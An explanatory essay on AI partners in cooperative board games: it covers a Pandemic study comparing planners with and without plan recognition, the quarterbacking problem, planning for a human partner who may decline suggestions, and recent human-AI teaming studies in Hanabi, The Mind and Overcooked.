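In June and July 2020, Sauma Chacón put the A* planner online and invited volunteers through Twitter, Facebook and Reddit to play with it. Each team had one person and one program, and they could communicate only through their moves.

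The program came in two versions, and participants were not told which one they had. One version used plan recognition to infer the person's goal from their recent actions, then planned its own moves to support that goal. The other assumed that the person would work towards whatever goal the program had chosen. To reduce the effect of luck, every game used one of five fixed shuffles, and the roles were always either scientist and medic or researcher and medic.

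The study had 116 participants, who played 187 games:

| Games | Plan recognition | Number of games | Win rate | Average cures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First game | No | 51 | 25.49% | 2.49 |
| First game | Yes | 65 | 27.69% | 2.72 |
| Later games | No | 39 | 41.02% | 2.92 |
| Later games | Yes | 32 | 40.63% | 3.09 |

The samples are far too small to tell which version wins more often. In first games, the win rates differed by 2.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 16 points. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size would require roughly 6,300 first games with each version. The difference in average cures was not statistically significant either.

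Later games went much better, perhaps because people had learned the game, the interface and how the program played. About 38% of participants had rated the interface difficult or very difficult, and more than a third had never played Pandemic before. But the people who came back may also have been keener or better players. A second game had a one-in-five chance of using the same shuffle as the first, and a participant who remembered the cards would have had an advantage.

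Sauma Chacón points out that teams with a person won more of their later games than the 34% that each version of the planner won when it played both seats. This comparison is misleading because the human games used only two of the six possible pairs of roles. The planner without plan recognition, playing both seats, won 49.50% of games as scientist and medic and 29.98% as researcher and medic. If the two pairs were equally common in the human games, its comparable win rate is about 40%. Compared with that, teams with a person did considerably worse in first games and about equally well in later ones.

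### What people thought of their partner

After their first game, 77 participants answered at least part of a survey. Of these, 32 had played with the basic planner and 45 with plan recognition. They rated the program's skill, how often they understood what it was trying to do, and how often it helped them with their own plans.

One statistical test found no significant difference between the versions on any of the three questions. Another found that the answers about understanding were distributed differently. The version with plan recognition received more of the lowest ratings and fewer of the highest, but more moderately positive ones. The thesis's abstract says that plan recognition made the program easier to understand, but the data better fit its conclusions, which say that the direction of the difference is unclear.

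People's ratings of skill correlated strongly with their ratings of helpfulness (0.69 for the basic planner and 0.76 for plan recognition) and less strongly with their ratings of understanding (0.44 and 0.15). Participants seem to have judged a partner mainly by whether it helped them, although some people may give generous ratings on every question.

Experienced players didn't always rate wins above losses. Sauma Chacón read the records of their best- and worst-rated games with each version. The basic planner's worst-rated game was a win. While waiting for new cards, the program had travelled from London to New York, treated a disease there and gone back, which probably looked like a wasted turn. In its best-rated game, it played the medic and eradicated two diseases, but the team lost because both players had spent blue cards on travel and could no longer complete the last cure.

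These are only four games, and the reasons for the ratings are guesses. The results still suggest that a designer should measure win rates and opinions separately.

### When predicting a partner makes things worse

When every player was a program, plan recognition made no difference with two players but lowered the win rate in larger teams, probably because predictions went out of date between a player's turns. In easy games, the win rate fell by 3.7 percentage points with three players and 3.5 with four, both more than the margins of error of about two points. In medium games with three players, it fell by half a point, which could be chance.

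These tests can't show how useful plan recognition would be with people. Every seat used the same planner, so a program that assumed its partners would do what it would have done was usually right. That assumption is much less reliable with a human partner, and a correct prediction is more useful.

### Quarterbacking

Quarterbacking is when one player in a cooperative game works out the best moves and tells everyone else what to do. Hobbyists also call it the alpha player problem. According to *Alpha Players and In-Class Group Work* (2023), Pandemic's designer, Matt Leacock, said in an interview that designers have some responsibility for dealing with it.

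In *Why Cooperation Is Hard to Design*, a designer working on a cooperative mode for The Lord of the Rings: Ascension recalls a playtester who asked how playing with another person differed from having one player run an extra position. The designer answers that in most cooperative games there is little difference. If everyone wants the same result and can see the same things, the player who finds the best move has no reason to defer to the others.

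According to the essay, the usual remedies for quarterbacking don't fully work. Special abilities give players an identity, but the quarterback can still see everybody's options. Hidden information helps more, but regular groups learn to leak it through pauses, sighs and hints. Only conflicting goals, such as a secret traitor, give players a strong reason to ignore advice, but then the players no longer share an outcome.

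Some groups don't mind quarterbacking. The designer finds that it works well with children, and some people enjoy following a good plan. One reader of the essay solved the problem in Pandemic with a house rule that nobody comments on another player's turn unless asked.

A controller built to play every seat decides every player's moves, as a quarterbacking player does in a cooperative game. If it plays one seat and tells a person how to play the other, the team may win more games, but the person may have nothing left to decide.

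### Planning for a partner who may refuse

When a controller plays every seat, it can carry out both players' parts of a card handover. A human teammate may have a different plan, misunderstand the controller's suggestion or not want to follow it.

Suppose the controller plays the medic and a person plays the scientist. The team has a 0.40 chance of winning if both go to Manila, 0.22 if only the medic goes, and 0.30 if both treat diseases. Let q be the probability that the person follows the medic to Manila, and assume that the person will treat a city if the medic does. Going to Manila is the better move only if

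0.40q + 0.22(1 − q) > 0.30

which means that q must be above 4/9. A controller that assumes q = 1 will sometimes leave its medic waiting in Manila for nobody.

The controller can estimate q from how often the person has followed earlier suggestions, but it's better to explain the plan and ask before moving. If the person refuses, the controller should make a new plan that accounts for the refusal instead of proposing the same trip again. It should also seriously consider the person's plan, since the person may have noticed something its evaluation function leaves out.

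In many positions the controller has little reason to insist on one plan. If it estimates two plans from 100 separate simulations each and both win about 40% of the time, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points, so a plan that scores 42% isn't reliably better than one that scores 38%. The controller could run more simulations or use the same shuffles for both plans, but it could also let the person choose between them. That would reduce quarterbacking while barely affecting the team's chances of winning.

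A designer can test some of this before recruiting anyone. The controller could play with the priority list, the A* planner, and a partner that ignores a quarter or half of its suggestions. If its win rate drops sharply when its partner ignores some suggestions, the controller is not ready to play with people.

### Newer studies of human and AI teams

Simulated partners are convenient, but the results depend heavily on which ones the tester includes. *The Convention Gap* (2026) reports 4,900 games of Hanabi covering every pairing of seven programs. One program, Piers, averaged 17.6 points with a copy of itself and 13.4 over all its games. Much of the drop came from games with Flawed, a deliberately poor partner whose own average was 0.2. Without those games, Piers would have averaged nearly 16. A tester should therefore publish the score for each pairing as well as the average.

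*Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (2026) uses simulated partners to study how well people and AI models adapt to them. Its task is based on The Mind, in which two players must play their numbered cards in ascending order without seeing each other's hands. The only clue to a partner's lowest card is how long they wait before playing. Each simulated partner follows a known rule, so the researchers can measure whether a player has adjusted to it. This would be much harder if both players were adapting at once.

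What people know about their partner can also affect a study's results. In the Hanabi experiment from *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), participants played with another person or with one of two programs. The researchers told them which after two games but before they rated the partnership, so the knowledge could have affected their ratings but not how they played.

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) looks for moves that make people rate a Hanabi program as a poor teammate. An increase of one percentage point in plainly bad moves, such as playing a card already known not to fit, was associated with a drop of about 6.5 points in the teamwork rating. The relationship was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded two programs because their games tended to be very short, so the result needs a new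 test.

Training can make an AI partner more pleasant to play with. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024), people rated several AI partners on how well they adapted and how frustrating they were. They rated two of the agents trained with the paper's method better at adapting than the agents those two were based on, in both game layouts tested. They also found those two the least frustrating.

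Most of these experiments involve one person and one program, while Pandemic often has more players. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) includes both pairs and teams of two people and one AI in the cooking game Overcooked. Its 30 participants played with three AI partners and filled in a questionnaire about each. A Pandemic study could use the same arrangement to see what happens when two people agree on a plan and the controller chooses another.

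It is uncertain whether the programs that do best with simulated partners also do best with people. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that researchers rarely test this directly and describes a planned study with 100 participants. Each will play alone and with four types of AI partner, ten times with each type, and the analysis will compare the partners against that person's own baseline. This design would suit Pandemic well, because beginners and experts differ so much. Each participant could first play two seats alone and then play one seat beside each controller, on deals they hadn't seen before.
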